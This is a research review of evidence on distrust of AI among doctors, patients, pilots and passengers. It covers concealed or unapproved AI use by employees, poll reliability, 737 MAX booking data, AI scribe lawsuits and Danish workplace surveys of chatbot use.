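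The same clinicians rated generative AI as mildly useful for accurate assessment, at 4.30 out of 7, and a version customised for their institution as more useful, at 4.96. So they marked down colleagues for using a tool they thought was helpful. A doctor who understood this might well use AI and not mention it. Yang and colleagues asked how useful a customised tool would be, but not whether the penalty shrinks when the hospital has approved the tool. They recruited from a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, so those with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

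Colleagues who think less of AI users may also treat them differently. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that people give less help to coworkers who work with AI because they come to see those coworkers as dependent on it.

### How patients respond to AI

Research on patients' resistance to medical AI largely starts with *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), which attributes part of that resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that an algorithm is worse than a human at accounting for a patient's particular circumstances.

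Most later studies have also found that people prefer a doctor's advice to an AI system's. The review of earlier studies in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports less consistent findings when a doctor makes the decision with AI support. Some experiments, including Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge's, found that people accepted a doctor with AI support about as readily as a doctor working alone. Others found that disclosing the use of AI made the doctor seem less competent, empathic or trustworthy.

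Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, found a fairly small penalty for doctors described as using AI. They showed 1,276 US adults fictional adverts for family doctors, which either didn't mention AI or said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 with no mention of AI, 3.32 with administrative AI, 3.16 with diagnostic AI and 3.15 with AI for treatment. The differences between the three uses of AI were not statistically significant.

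Uniqueness neglect can't easily explain the result for administrative AI, because scheduling or paperwork software doesn't assess the patient's body. Worries about privacy, or about doctors spending less time with patients, are a better explanation. This matters for AI scribes, which many patients would probably consider administrative.

A follow-up study, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), compared adverts for doctors who use AI with adverts for doctors who "never" use it. The 1,030 participants were less willing to book with the AI users, and would travel less far, wait less long and pay less to see them. The statement about AI explained about 7% of the variation in willingness to book, 3% for travel, 2% for waiting and 1% for payment. These percentages were lowest for the questions that came closest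 to measuring a sacrifice, but answers to those questions also varied widely, which would lower the percentages anyway.

Because the comparison doctors advertised that they never use AI, part of the gap may be a reward for refusing AI rather than a penalty for using it. If so, some practices could gain patients by advertising themselves as AI-free. Participants under 45 reacted more strongly against AI than older ones, which counts against the expectation that distrust will fade as younger patients replace older ones. That analysis wasn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

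Labels can also lower ratings of identical advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read advice written by ChatGPT. Those who believed another online worker had written it rated it as more effective, higher in quality and more authentic than did those who knew its source, and recommended more strongly that people follow it.

Patients who already know their doctor may care less about AI use than people judging a stranger from an advert, who have little else to go on. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their own doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and some said they would think better of the doctor for keeping up.

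### Willingness to fly with one pilot

Experimenters can't put passengers on a single-pilot airliner because the rules require two pilots, so this research depends on imagined flights. In *Which Passenger Emotions Mediate the Relationship Between Type of Pilot Configuration*, Rice and Winter (2015) examined which emotions connect crew make-up with people's willingness to fly. Later vignette research found that people prefer flights with two pilots, and that negative feelings about a single pilot lower their trust, which makes them less willing to board.

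Passengers who object to flying with one pilot may not object to AI. *Measuring willingness to fly onboard aircraft* (Hanaran, Angelo and colleagues, 2024) separated the two objections by comparing flights with two pilots, one pilot with traditional automation, and one pilot with AI. Comparing only the first and last wouldn't show whether passengers disliked the AI or the absence of a second pilot.

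Price may matter too. In focus groups and a survey for *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, Stewart and Harris found distrust of the technology but also signs that large savings could persuade passengers to fly on such aircraft. Most vignettes leave out the fare, which is a serious omission because many passengers choose the cheapest ticket.

Pilots are more firmly opposed. Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, surveyed 125 current, former and trainee pilots, and 80.8% rejected flying with a reduced crew. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 2.12 to leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests, and 1.59 to having a single pilot for the whole flight. Pilots who trusted automation more were more accepting. Worry about their jobs was not significantly related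 to acceptance. However, the scale for job worry was only moderately reliable, and the survey can't establish causation.

### What vignettes cannot show

Vignettes are good at isolating a cause. If two groups read adverts that differ only in one line about AI, that line explains the difference between their average answers. But the answers are stated preferences (what people say they would accept), which can differ a lot from revealed preferences (what people do when they have a choice).

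Participants in a vignette experiment face no consequences for refusing, whereas a patient who turns down a real doctor may wait weeks for another, and a passenger who avoids an airline may pay more or arrive later. Hypothetical acceptance can also be unrealistic, as when one participant in the 2026 advert experiment was willing to travel more than 10,000 minutes, or about a week, to see a family doctor.

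Vignette experiments also take place in one sitting, so they can't show whether distrust fades with exposure, as Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees reported, or grows after the first mistake. The mention of AI is unusually prominent in a vignette. Reis and colleagues point out that real patients know more about a doctor than an advert tells them, so AI may matter less to their decision.

Vignettes are also weak evidence about hidden use, because the experimenter always reveals the AI. In real life, the doctor often decides whether to mention it, so a vignette can estimate the penalty a doctor would face for disclosing AI use but not how many doctors disclose it.

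### Using less or hiding it

Disapproval can reduce visible AI use, but it also gives people a reason to hide the rest. In the Upwork experiment, workers couldn't hide switching answers from an evaluator who saw the records, so the fall in their use of the supplied AI was real. They could have consulted another AI on their own computers before giving their first answer. If many had done so, the watched group's first answers should have been better than the private group's, but they were about equally accurate. However, workers spent only about 21 seconds on average on a first answer, so a second tool would have been inconvenient, whereas a doctor with a long letter to write has more to gain from using one.

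*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) uses real money to show how strong the reason to hide AI use can be. Participants first counted emojis in a grid, some with access to an AI system's correct answers, and could earn a £1 bonus. Then 491 UK adults could spend some of their own 40p to destroy part of that bonus, with no benefit to themselves.

Punishers destroyed about 10% of the bonus when the person had no access to AI, and 36% when they knew the person had used it on all five tasks. When they had only the person's own report, they destroyed 32% of the bonus of someone who admitted using AI on every task and 11.5% of the bonus of someone who claimed not to have used it. Heavy users who admitted it therefore lost about 4p less than those whose use the system revealed, but they would have lost about 21p less by lying. Punishers were slightly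 suspicious of people who claimed not to have used AI, taking about 2p more from them than from people whose non-use they could see, but this was far too little to make lying unprofitable.

Counting emojis is very different from treating patients, and some of the punishers may have resented easy money more than AI. The people reporting their own use also had to make a statement, whereas at work they could say nothing. The experiment measures the temptation to conceal AI use, not how many people conceal it. Freelancers face a similar temptation because ratings and reviews affect whether they get more work, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026).

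Researchers need both people's own accounts and independent evidence of what they did to separate concealment from lower use. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) comes close to having both. Its 208 participants wrote descriptions over a series of rounds while software recorded whether they pasted in text. When asked at the end, 13 said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. When the question came with a payment that depended on a detection tool, 29 conceded that their writing might count as AI-generated. Only half of the 26 people who had pasted text in 18 or more rounds conceded this. Pasting is an imperfect sign of AI use, since people can paste their own writing, and 13 of the 29 who conceded had never pasted anything.

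Researchers who can't record behaviour can ask about it indirectly. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. The two figures should roughly match, because they describe the same population. In a second survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and the fear of looking incompetent. If 90% is right, a third of the users denied using AI. But students have to guess what their peers do, and if they guess too high, fewer users are hiding it.

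A list experiment estimates how many people have done something sensitive without requiring anyone to admit it. Researchers give one group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% have done the sensitive thing. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a two-list version in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* to study AI use among online research participants. They asked 504 people directly whether they had used AI to help complete a study, and gave the lists to another 1,996. The same comparison inside a hospital or law firm would estimate how far a direct question undercounts unapproved use, but it would need a large staff because the method is much less precise than asking directly.

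Researchers can't apply the same correction to every survey, because the direction of the error depends on the workplace. When Imas discussed the student study in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that people might overstate their AI use where employers want them to use it, and Imas agreed that context matters. Surveys could then overstate AI use at firms that promote it and understate it at firms that ban it, making the bans look more effective than they were.

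## Surveys of patients and passengers, and what they can act on

Patients can't refuse a doctor's use of AI if they don't know about it. In the last week of June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults whether, to the best of their knowledge, any doctor or other healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care. Only 16% said yes, while 37% said no and 46% weren't sure. Of those who said yes, 22% thought they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it, which is three or four in every hundred adults overall.

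The 46% who were unsure can't object to a particular tool. They could ask whether AI is being used, or tell the doctor not to use any, though Temsah and colleagues pointed out that staff would find it hard to know what such a request covers. The 37% who said no have even less reason to ask, and some of them are surely wrong, since AI is increasingly common in hospitals and doctors' offices. Pew couldn't check the answers against medical records, so the size of the error is unknown.

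Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* found that people with a postgraduate degree were about as likely as those with a high-school education or less to be unsure whether a provider had used AI in their care (48% and 46%). The postgraduates were more likely to say that a provider had used it (25% against 11%).

The survey also found that 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care. 63% wanted more say, three times as many as were comfortable with what they had. This doesn't show how many would refuse AI, because it takes no effort to tell a survey that you want more say, and some of these people might use it to accept AI.

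Pew's questions about disclosure are more useful for AI scribes. About eight in ten adults thought a provider should tell them if AI was used for a diagnosis or to analyse scans, 72% if it took notes during an appointment, and 56% if it scheduled one. On disclosure, respondents' views of scribes were therefore closer to their views of diagnostic AI than of scheduling software.

### Refusing the doctor's AI and using one's own

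Polls by Ohio State University suggest that Americans are becoming warier of AI in their own care. The share open to it fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, yet 51% said they had used AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University also found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement. The share who thought AI gave better medical advice than people fell by five percentage points, though mainly because more respondents thought it did about as well.

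The 51% looks high next to other polls. In February 2026 only about three in ten adults told KFF, a health research organisation, that they had sought health information from AI tools in the past year, according to PBS, while about eight in ten had asked a professional. In Pew's survey 29% of chatbot users, or about 15% of all adults, used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. The 51% may be higher because people interpreted "important health decision" broadly. Even by the lower figures, tens of millions of people take health questions to a chatbot that no hospital has checked.

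Consumers appear to refuse AI selectively, objecting to their doctor's AI while using their own. One likely reason is control, because someone who types symptoms into a chatbot decides what to reveal and can ignore the answer, whereas an AI scribe in the consulting room is somebody else's choice. This would fit Harari and Amir's finding that people dislike AI help more when they didn't ask for it. Privacy from the doctor may also be part of the appeal, since 35% of the chatbot users in Pew's survey used one for health information they were uncomfortable talking about.

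The Ohio State survey percentages don't show how many of the 58% who were not open to AI in their care were also among the 51% who had used it for a health decision. The overlap could be as small as 9% of respondents. The Coalition for Health AI looked at this more directly in a survey conducted by NORC at the University of Chicago, and found no clear evidence of a group that regularly uses AI in healthcare and also strongly distrusts it (CHAI, 2026). The typical selective refuser is therefore probably someone with moderate doubts who makes an exception for a convenient tool.

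Moderate doubts are common. In the CHAI survey, 75% of respondents used AI but only 13% felt very comfortable with it, and 51% said AI made them trust healthcare less, while 12% said more. More than 80% said their trust would rise with clear accountability measures. Oversight reassured people about most uses, but only about 28% trusted AI in insurance even with a clinician reviewing it.

Patients seem to object mainly to AI working alone. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people how they would want their medical scans read, even if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Of the respondents, 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% only a human and 3% only AI. A safety standard could meet this objection by requiring a clinician to check the AI's reading, and a patient who asks for that is closer to what Hirschman called voice than to exit. But these are stated preferences,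 and respondents did not have to pay for the second reader.

CHAI also found that telling patients about AI use doesn't build trust by itself, and may lower it if they hear nothing about oversight. Hospitals therefore have a reason not to disclose AI use, as do doctors whose colleagues disapprove of it, so the patients who most want to be told may be the least likely to find out.

### How far to trust each poll

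Pew and NORC draw their panels by random selection, so every adult has a known chance of being included and the pollster can estimate how far the sample might be off. Pew's full sample has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, and weighting by age or education can't fully correct for whatever made them sign up. People who answer online polls for money may well use chatbots more than other adults do.

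Vendor polls often don't explain how the company found its respondents. Wolters Kluwer's *Do patients trust AI in healthcare enough to use it?* reports that 81% of patients expect their health system to have explicitly approved the AI tools their doctor uses for clinical decisions. That is plausible, and worrying if doctors use unapproved tools, but the company sells approved tools and gives no sampling method. The company also reports that 81% of men are "extremely/somewhat confident" in AI answers to their health questions. Combining the two answers makes a figure like this look strong. In Pew's survey, 46% of those who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, and adding "somewhat helpful" would raise that to 94%.

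### What passengers say

Most polls about cockpit crews come from organisations that want to keep two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA, 2024) publicised a global survey by the International Transport Workers' Federation and commissioned its own poll. In Australia, the polling firm Redbridge questioned 1,022 adults for the pilots' union AIPA, which published the results in *Passengers reject single-pilot flights*. Two other polls have no union sponsor. YouGov surveyed 1,126 US citizens from its opt-in panel in June 2026, and NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, published an online Ipsos survey of 1,220 adults in *Public sees aviation as vital to UK economy and global connectivity* (2026).

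| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transport workers' federation, via ALPA | Not comfortable flying with no pilot on board | 76% |
| ALPA | Never comfortable without two pilots | 73% |
| AIPA | Would feel less safe with one pilot | 89% |
| YouGov | Definitely wouldn't let AI fly their plane without human oversight | 65% |
| NATS | Uncomfortable with AI managing air traffic control without human oversight | 76% |

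The answers lean the same way regardless of who paid for the survey, so union funding probably doesn't explain the dislike. But three of the five questions describe aircraft or air traffic with no human in charge, which no airline is about to offer. Manufacturers' nearer-term idea is to have one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests, and a passenger who rejects having no human in charge could still tolerate that.

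Feeling less safe also doesn't necessarily mean refusing to fly. Australian Aviation breaks down the 89% in the Redbridge poll into 65% who would feel much less safe and 24% who would feel a little less safe, and reports that 83% would be more reluctant to book. "More reluctant" could mean anything from brief hesitation to refusal, and the question, as reported, didn't mention a cheaper fare.

### What passengers did about the 737 MAX

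Nobody can book a single-pilot airliner yet, but passengers have had a chance to avoid an aircraft they said they feared, the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators grounded it in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and airlines began flying it again in December 2020. In a Bank of America survey at the end of 2019, only a fifth of travellers said they would fly on the MAX as soon as it returned, and more than two thirds said they would wait over six months or never fly on it. AVweb's *Flying Public Has Mixed View Of The 737 MAX* reports a Barclays poll in which 44% of respondents said they would wait at least a year. It also reports an estimate by the bank UBS that only about 3% would actually avoid the aircraft, since 57% of people put the ticket price first when booking and 3% put the aircraft model first.

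Bookings came closer to the UBS estimate. For an MIT master's thesis, *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, Zhang (2020) used seat maps on airline websites to count occupied seats on flights that airlines planned to switch to the MAX later that year. On American Airlines' route from Miami to New York LaGuardia, 5 of the 12 nonstop flights were due to switch on 18 August. Those flights held 51.4% of the route's occupied seats in the two weeks before that date and 50.1% in the two weeks after. After Zhang adjusted for the weekday, the price difference and how far ahead the flight was, the MAX appeared to reduce the affected flights' share of the route's bookings by 3.6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, and the margin of error runs from roughly no loss to a loss of eight points. On Air Canada's route from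 Calgary to Toronto, the affected flights' share rose from 15% to 21%, which could also be due to chance.

Zhang's data cover only two routes and people who booked months ahead, at the start of the pandemic. They can't rule out that a modest minority avoided the MAX. But if two thirds of travellers had avoided it, the Miami flights would have been nearly empty.

When American Airlines returned the 737 MAX to service in December 2020, it told passengers they were booked on one and let them change for free. Even so, 13 of its first 14 MAX flights were more than 90% full, according to Skift (2021). Those flights overstate passengers' willingness to fly on the MAX, because the first ones carried officials and aviation enthusiasts and the rest fell over the New Year holiday. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that same month, 57% had said they were unlikely to fly on one. Gol, the Brazilian airline that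 was first to bring the MAX back, filled 81% of its seats that December, one point below the year before, as The Independent reported. That figure also covers Gol's older 737s, and the airline was running about a third fewer flights. By August 2021, Russell and Unnikrishnan (2021) had concluded in *The 737 Max Is Back* that most passengers didn't know they were on a MAX and that those who did seemed not to care.

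Some passengers did avoid the Boeing 737 MAX 9 for a while in 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight on 5 January. AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* reported that searches on the travel site Kayak that excluded the MAX 9 rose fifteenfold, though the total may still have been small if few people had excluded it before. Skift (2024) reported that Alaska's chief commercial officer acknowledged "book away", meaning passengers choosing other flights. But the airline's business-travel revenue rose 22% that quarter, and Alaska Air Group (2024) reported record first-quarter revenue of $2.2 billion. Boeing also paid it $162 million for its losses, which came from the grounding as well as from nervous passengers, so the accounts don't isolate the effect of refusal.

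Older cases suggest that avoidance fades. Zhang summarises two studies of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 by Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician, and colleagues. Six to nine months after a 1979 crash that killed 273 people, the market shares of airlines flying the DC-10 showed no significant change. After another DC-10 crash, at Sioux City in 1989, bookings on 14 routes fell substantially but recovered within six months. In a 2020 article for INFORMS, an operations research society, Barnett also argued that airlines can cut fares to offset resistance, in which case full aircraft don't prove that passengers had no objections.

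It is unclear how well any of this applies to single-pilot flying. Passengers could believe that Boeing had fixed the MAX, but having only one pilot is a permanent feature of a single-pilot flight, and pilots' unions would keep reminding passengers of it. But single-pilot flying would have no history of crashes at launch, and passengers would need to learn how many pilots a flight carries. The MAX case is probably a better guide to the size of the gap between polls and bookings than to how long avoidance would last.

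Passengers who do care which aircraft they fly on may not be able to avoid one by booking carefully. Buckley (2024) describes such a case in *'I want to get off the plane.' The passengers refusing to fly*. Ed Pierson chose an Alaska Airlines flight in 2023 because it wasn't on a Boeing 737 MAX, but he ended up on one anyway and got off.

### From distrust to a decision

Distrust slows adoption only if it reaches someone who can delay or drop a tool. Patients and passengers have at least four ways to reach such a person, but few of these have documented successes.

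Consent rules give patients the most direct way to refuse. In California, recording a consultation with an AI scribe generally requires everyone's consent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Abridge, which makes one of these scribes, publishes scripts that clinicians can use to ask for consent, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. A patient who hears the script can say no. The most direct measure of patient refusal would be a count of how many do, but Pew asked people how much say they thought they had, not whether they had ever refused.

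Passengers' choice of airline has worked as pressure, at least briefly. Alaska's passengers booked with other airlines after the panel blew out, although they were avoiding a badly built aircraft and not AI. In medicine, the evidence still comes mostly from Reis and colleagues, who showed people adverts for doctors and found them less willing to book with those who use AI. Patients could act on that preference only if clinics advertised their AI use, and CHAI's findings on disclosure suggest why clinics might not.

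Patients who never got the chance to refuse can sue. A patient of Sharp HealthCare, in San Diego, sued in November 2025 after reading the notes of a July appointment and learning that a clinic had recorded it with Abridge. De Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that the suit also alleges Sharp falsely documented that patients had consented. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists a second California case with similar claims, *Stewart v. Kurien*.

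More suits followed in 2026. Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court on 8 April, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a November class action in Pittsburgh under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, concerning Allegheny Health Network, which includes the hospital where nurses won AI protections in their contract.

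The parent who sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio went further and asked the court to bar the hospital from using the scribe, according to Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. The parent says staff never mentioned the recording, and that Abridge used such recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. A ban would slow adoption, but a hospital's cheapest response to most of these suits is to ask patients properly for consent and keep recording. That would slow adoption very little, though later patients would get the chance to refuse, which the plaintiffs say they never had.

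Courts may not give patients much more than that. In one of the first US rulings on these tools, a judge in Washington state held that patients have no right to the recordings, likening the audio to handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A patient who suspects an error in the scribe's note might then be unable to check it against what was said.

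Legislators hear about public distrust mostly from organisations that survey it. In July 2018, while Congress was considering a bill to fund research on flying cargo aircraft with one pilot, ALPA paid for a poll in which 69% opposed the plan, according to Ipsos' *Few Would be Comfortable with Flying on Pilotless Airliners*. The question described the bill as a first step towards removing all pilots from all airlines, a description that would lead many people to oppose it. During the same debate, ALPA publicised a finding that 81% of Americans would not be comfortable on an aircraft without pilots. These figures are not evidence that any member of Congress changed a vote.

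Pilots, however, are well placed to persuade the public. AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation*, a probability poll from February 2025, found that Americans had the most confidence in pilots to keep air travel safe and the least in federal agencies. Patients have no comparable organisation to voice their doubts about AI, though the NHS opt-outs over Palantir were raised in Parliament.

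## Use of unapproved AI where employers withhold it

Patients often don't know whether their doctor uses AI, and if the doctor uses it on a phone, the hospital may not know either. An employer that refuses to buy an AI tool can learn how much use it prevented only by asking its staff, who have reasons to underreport their use. The evidence therefore comes mostly from surveys, plus one large comparison of workplaces and one national ban.

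### How many doctors use AI at all

The highest figure comes from the American Medical Association, a professional body for US doctors. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 81% of doctors reported "awareness or use" of AI in their practice early this year. The executive summary counts all of them as current users and compares that share with 38% in 2023.

That comparison mixes two measures. The AMA gave doctors a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which they had incorporated into their practice, and 72% chose at least one. The 81% also includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The comparable figures are 38% for 2023, 48% for 2024 and 72% for 2026, so use has still nearly doubled since 2023. The list had only 15 items in 2024, which may explain a little of the rise.

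Much of the growth came from doctors using AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, which they can do without the hospital's help. The share doing so rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026. The share using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, which is much easier with a link to the patient record, rose only from 21% to 28%.

The AMA survey doesn't separate approved from unapproved use, so a steep rise in total use could come from hospitals approving tools quickly or from doctors using tools their hospitals hadn't approved. The distinction hardly applies to the 23% of respondents who own at least part of their practice, since they can help decide what it approves. Among respondents, 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with tools their institution didn't provide, compared with 42% for tools it did.

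### Tools that doctors find for themselves

The UK evidence comes closer to measuring unapproved use. *How are GPs using AI?*, from the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, reports a 2025 survey of 2,108 general practitioners (GPs), the UK's family doctors, conducted with the Royal College of General Practitioners. Of those surveyed, 28% used AI in clinical practice, with 13% using only tools their practice provided, 11% using only tools they had obtained independently, and 4% using both. So 15% of all respondents, and just over half of those who used AI, used at least one tool they had obtained themselves.

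An AI tool that a GP has found independently isn't necessarily forbidden. Many GPs are partners who own their practice, so they may be entitled to approve the tools they choose. Rules also vary by area. In focus groups, GPs told the Nuffield Trust that some integrated care boards, the NHS bodies that plan local services, forbid all AI use, while others actively encourage pilots. The rules can change after a GP has started using a tool. In June 2025 NHS England asked GPs not to use AI scribes that fell short of its standards, according to *AI scribes spread rapidly across UK primary care*.

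A GP who uses ChatGPT in a practice that has never discussed AI is using an unapproved tool, but nobody has refused it, so that use doesn't count towards the leak rate. The 15% is best read as an upper limit on the share of GPs who were getting round a refusal, and the true share could be far lower.

GPs who used their own tools were about as concerned about the risks as those who used tools selected by their practice. In both groups, 80% were concerned about liability. Clinical errors concerned 70% of GPs using their own tools and 69% of those using practice-selected ones. This suggests that private tools aren't used mainly by careless doctors.

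*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports on annual surveys that put the same questions to about 1,000 UK GPs. The share who had used generative AI in clinical practice rose from 20% in February 2024 to 25% in January 2025. In the 2025 survey, 85% said their employer had not encouraged its use in the past 12 months and 91% said their employer had not prohibited it, so at least three quarters worked somewhere that had done neither. Of those who used generative AI, 71% had used ChatGPT, and about a quarter had used a tool to suggest diagnoses or treatments.

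Only 35 GPs (3%) reported a ban, and they were more likely than other GPs to have used generative AI. Blease and colleagues published a test statistic but no percentage. The statistic corresponds to roughly 15 users among the 35, compared with about nine if they had used it at the same rate as other GPs.

The result shows little more than that many doctors who work under a ban have tried AI tools at some point. It does not show that bans make doctors use AI. The question was whether GPs had ever used it, so one who stopped on the day of the ban still counts as a user. People who use a tool also have more reason to find out what the rule is, and some employers ban AI because they discover that staff are using it. Samsung did so in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on software that finds unapproved AI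 on company computers. The number of GPs was also small, and the result was not adjusted for age or practice size.

The Swedish survey described earlier can't supply a rate either, because Petersson and colleagues didn't set out to measure frequency, but it suggests what doctors want from these tools. The 357 doctors who took part, about 64% of those invited, described four kinds of use: clinical decisions, administration, keeping up with research, and curiosity. Petersson and colleagues report that some doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion as they would a colleague, for example on a rare disease, and that doctors used these tools to make up for gaps in their hospital's own systems. If so, a hospital that bans chatbots leaves those gaps unfilled. Doctors interested in technology may have been more likely to reply, though.

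In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 17% of US health workers admitted using unauthorised tools. The share was 15% among doctors and 19% among administrators, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. One in ten of all respondents had used such a tool for direct patient care. A further 40% had seen an unauthorised tool in their organisation but hadn't used it, according to EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*. Together with the 17% who had used one, they make up the 57% in Fierce Healthcare's headline.

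The 40% doesn't necessarily mean that far more than 17% are using these tools without admitting it, because ten colleagues can notice one doctor consulting a chatbot on a ward round. Most of the 57% only saw a tool, so that figure doesn't measure use. Wolters Kluwer sells approved tools, so it gains if hospital managers read the larger number as a warning.

### Beyond medicine

The broadest survey, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, covers 48,000 people around the world. According to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI*, 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, and they more often used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). At least 12% of regular users therefore used both, and between 28% and 58% used only public tools.

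In the same survey, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy. That figure may include more than shadow AI, because pasting a client's confidential file into an approved chatbot can also break a policy. But 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI, which fits the experiments on concealment and suggests that managers who rely on staff to tell them will undercount its use. An earlier survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, in 2024, found that 78% of people who used AI at work were bringing their own tools. KPMG and Microsoft both sell products or advice to employers worried about unapproved AI, so they have the same kind of interest as Wolters Kluwer.

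There is less evidence on how harmful the unapproved use is. IBM reported in 2025 that one organisation in five had suffered a data breach because of shadow AI, and that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. This is only weak evidence that unapproved use does more harm per use than approved use. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may be careless about security in general, and would then pay more for a breach regardless of how its staff used AI.

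### Comparing workplaces in Denmark

These surveys don't compare people who have an approved tool with similar people who don't, so they can't show the effect of withholding one. The best comparison comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. The survey covered the 11 occupations in their earlier ChatGPT study, which include legal professionals but not doctors or pilots. They asked what employers had done about AI chatbots and how much workers used them, and compared people in the same occupation with similar age, gender and experience.

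Among workers whose employers did not encourage chatbots, provide one or offer training, 41% had used a chatbot for work at least once and 7% did so every day. Among workers whose employers did all three, 93% had used one for work and 28% did so every day. The first group was therefore 44% as likely as the second to have ever used a chatbot for work, and 25% as likely to use one daily.

The ratios of 44% for any use and 25% for daily use are poor estimates of the leak rate, for several reasons. If they were accurate, withholding AI would cut daily use by three quarters. The break-even leak rate was one third in the earlier model, where an unapproved use does three times the harm of an approved one. Refusal would therefore reduce harm if daily use is the right measure and increase it if any use is.

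Most of the workers whose employers did nothing were not under a ban. Only about 6% of all the workers said their employer prohibited chatbots, while 21% said it allowed them without encouraging them. The rest of those without encouragement said there was no policy or didn't know of one. Bans therefore covered about a tenth of the workers whose employers didn't encourage use. If the proportion was similar where employers did nothing, the 41% average doesn't show whether bans work. It is consistent with every worker under a ban obeying it, as long as about 46% of the others used chatbots, and also with bans having no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard note that bans persist mainly in jobs with sensitive data or a high need for accuracy, such as financial advice and law, where a separate comparison would be most useful.

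The comparison group is also a poor match, because its employers encouraged and trained staff, which goes well beyond approval, while the leak rate is a share of the use that approval alone would bring. As the table shows, the ratios change a lot with the choice of comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard give most of these figures directly. The daily figures for employers that only provided a chatbot or only offered training come from adding Humlum and Vestergaard's estimated increases to the 7%.

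| What the employer did | Ever used a chatbot at work | Used one daily | Use where the employer did nothing, as a share of this: ever | Daily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 41% | 7% | | |
| Provided a chatbot only | 57% | 8% | 72% | about 90% |
| Offered training only | 69% | 9% | 59% | about 80% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% | 18% | 54% | 39% |
| All three | 93% | 28% | 44% | 25% |

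Employers that bought a chatbot and said nothing more about it had hardly any more daily users than employers that did nothing. Withholding AI could therefore prevent most daily use if the employer would otherwise have promoted the tool and trained everyone. If the employer would only have bought some licences and sent round an email, withholding it prevents very little, and nearly everyone who would have used the tool every day is using one anyway.

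Workplaces that encouraged AI use might also have had keener staff to begin with. Humlum and Vestergaard's results held when they controlled for the firm's age, size and productivity and for each worker's tasks, and observable differences between firms explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. They still call the comparison descriptive. A marketing team that was already using ChatGPT every day in 2023 might have persuaded its boss to encourage it, which would make the encouragement look more effective than it was. Workers also reported their employers' policies themselves, and about 18% didn't know what the policy was.

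These figures also count people rather than uses. The number of daily users is a better measure, but it still gives equal weight to a worker who asks one question a day and one who drafts every letter with the tool.

In the survey, 70% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing said the tools saved them time, compared with about 79% where employers encouraged use. Workers therefore seem to get most of the benefit without their employer's support, at least in their own opinion. When an employer refuses AI, workers who obey lose that benefit, and the others have a reason to keep using the tools.

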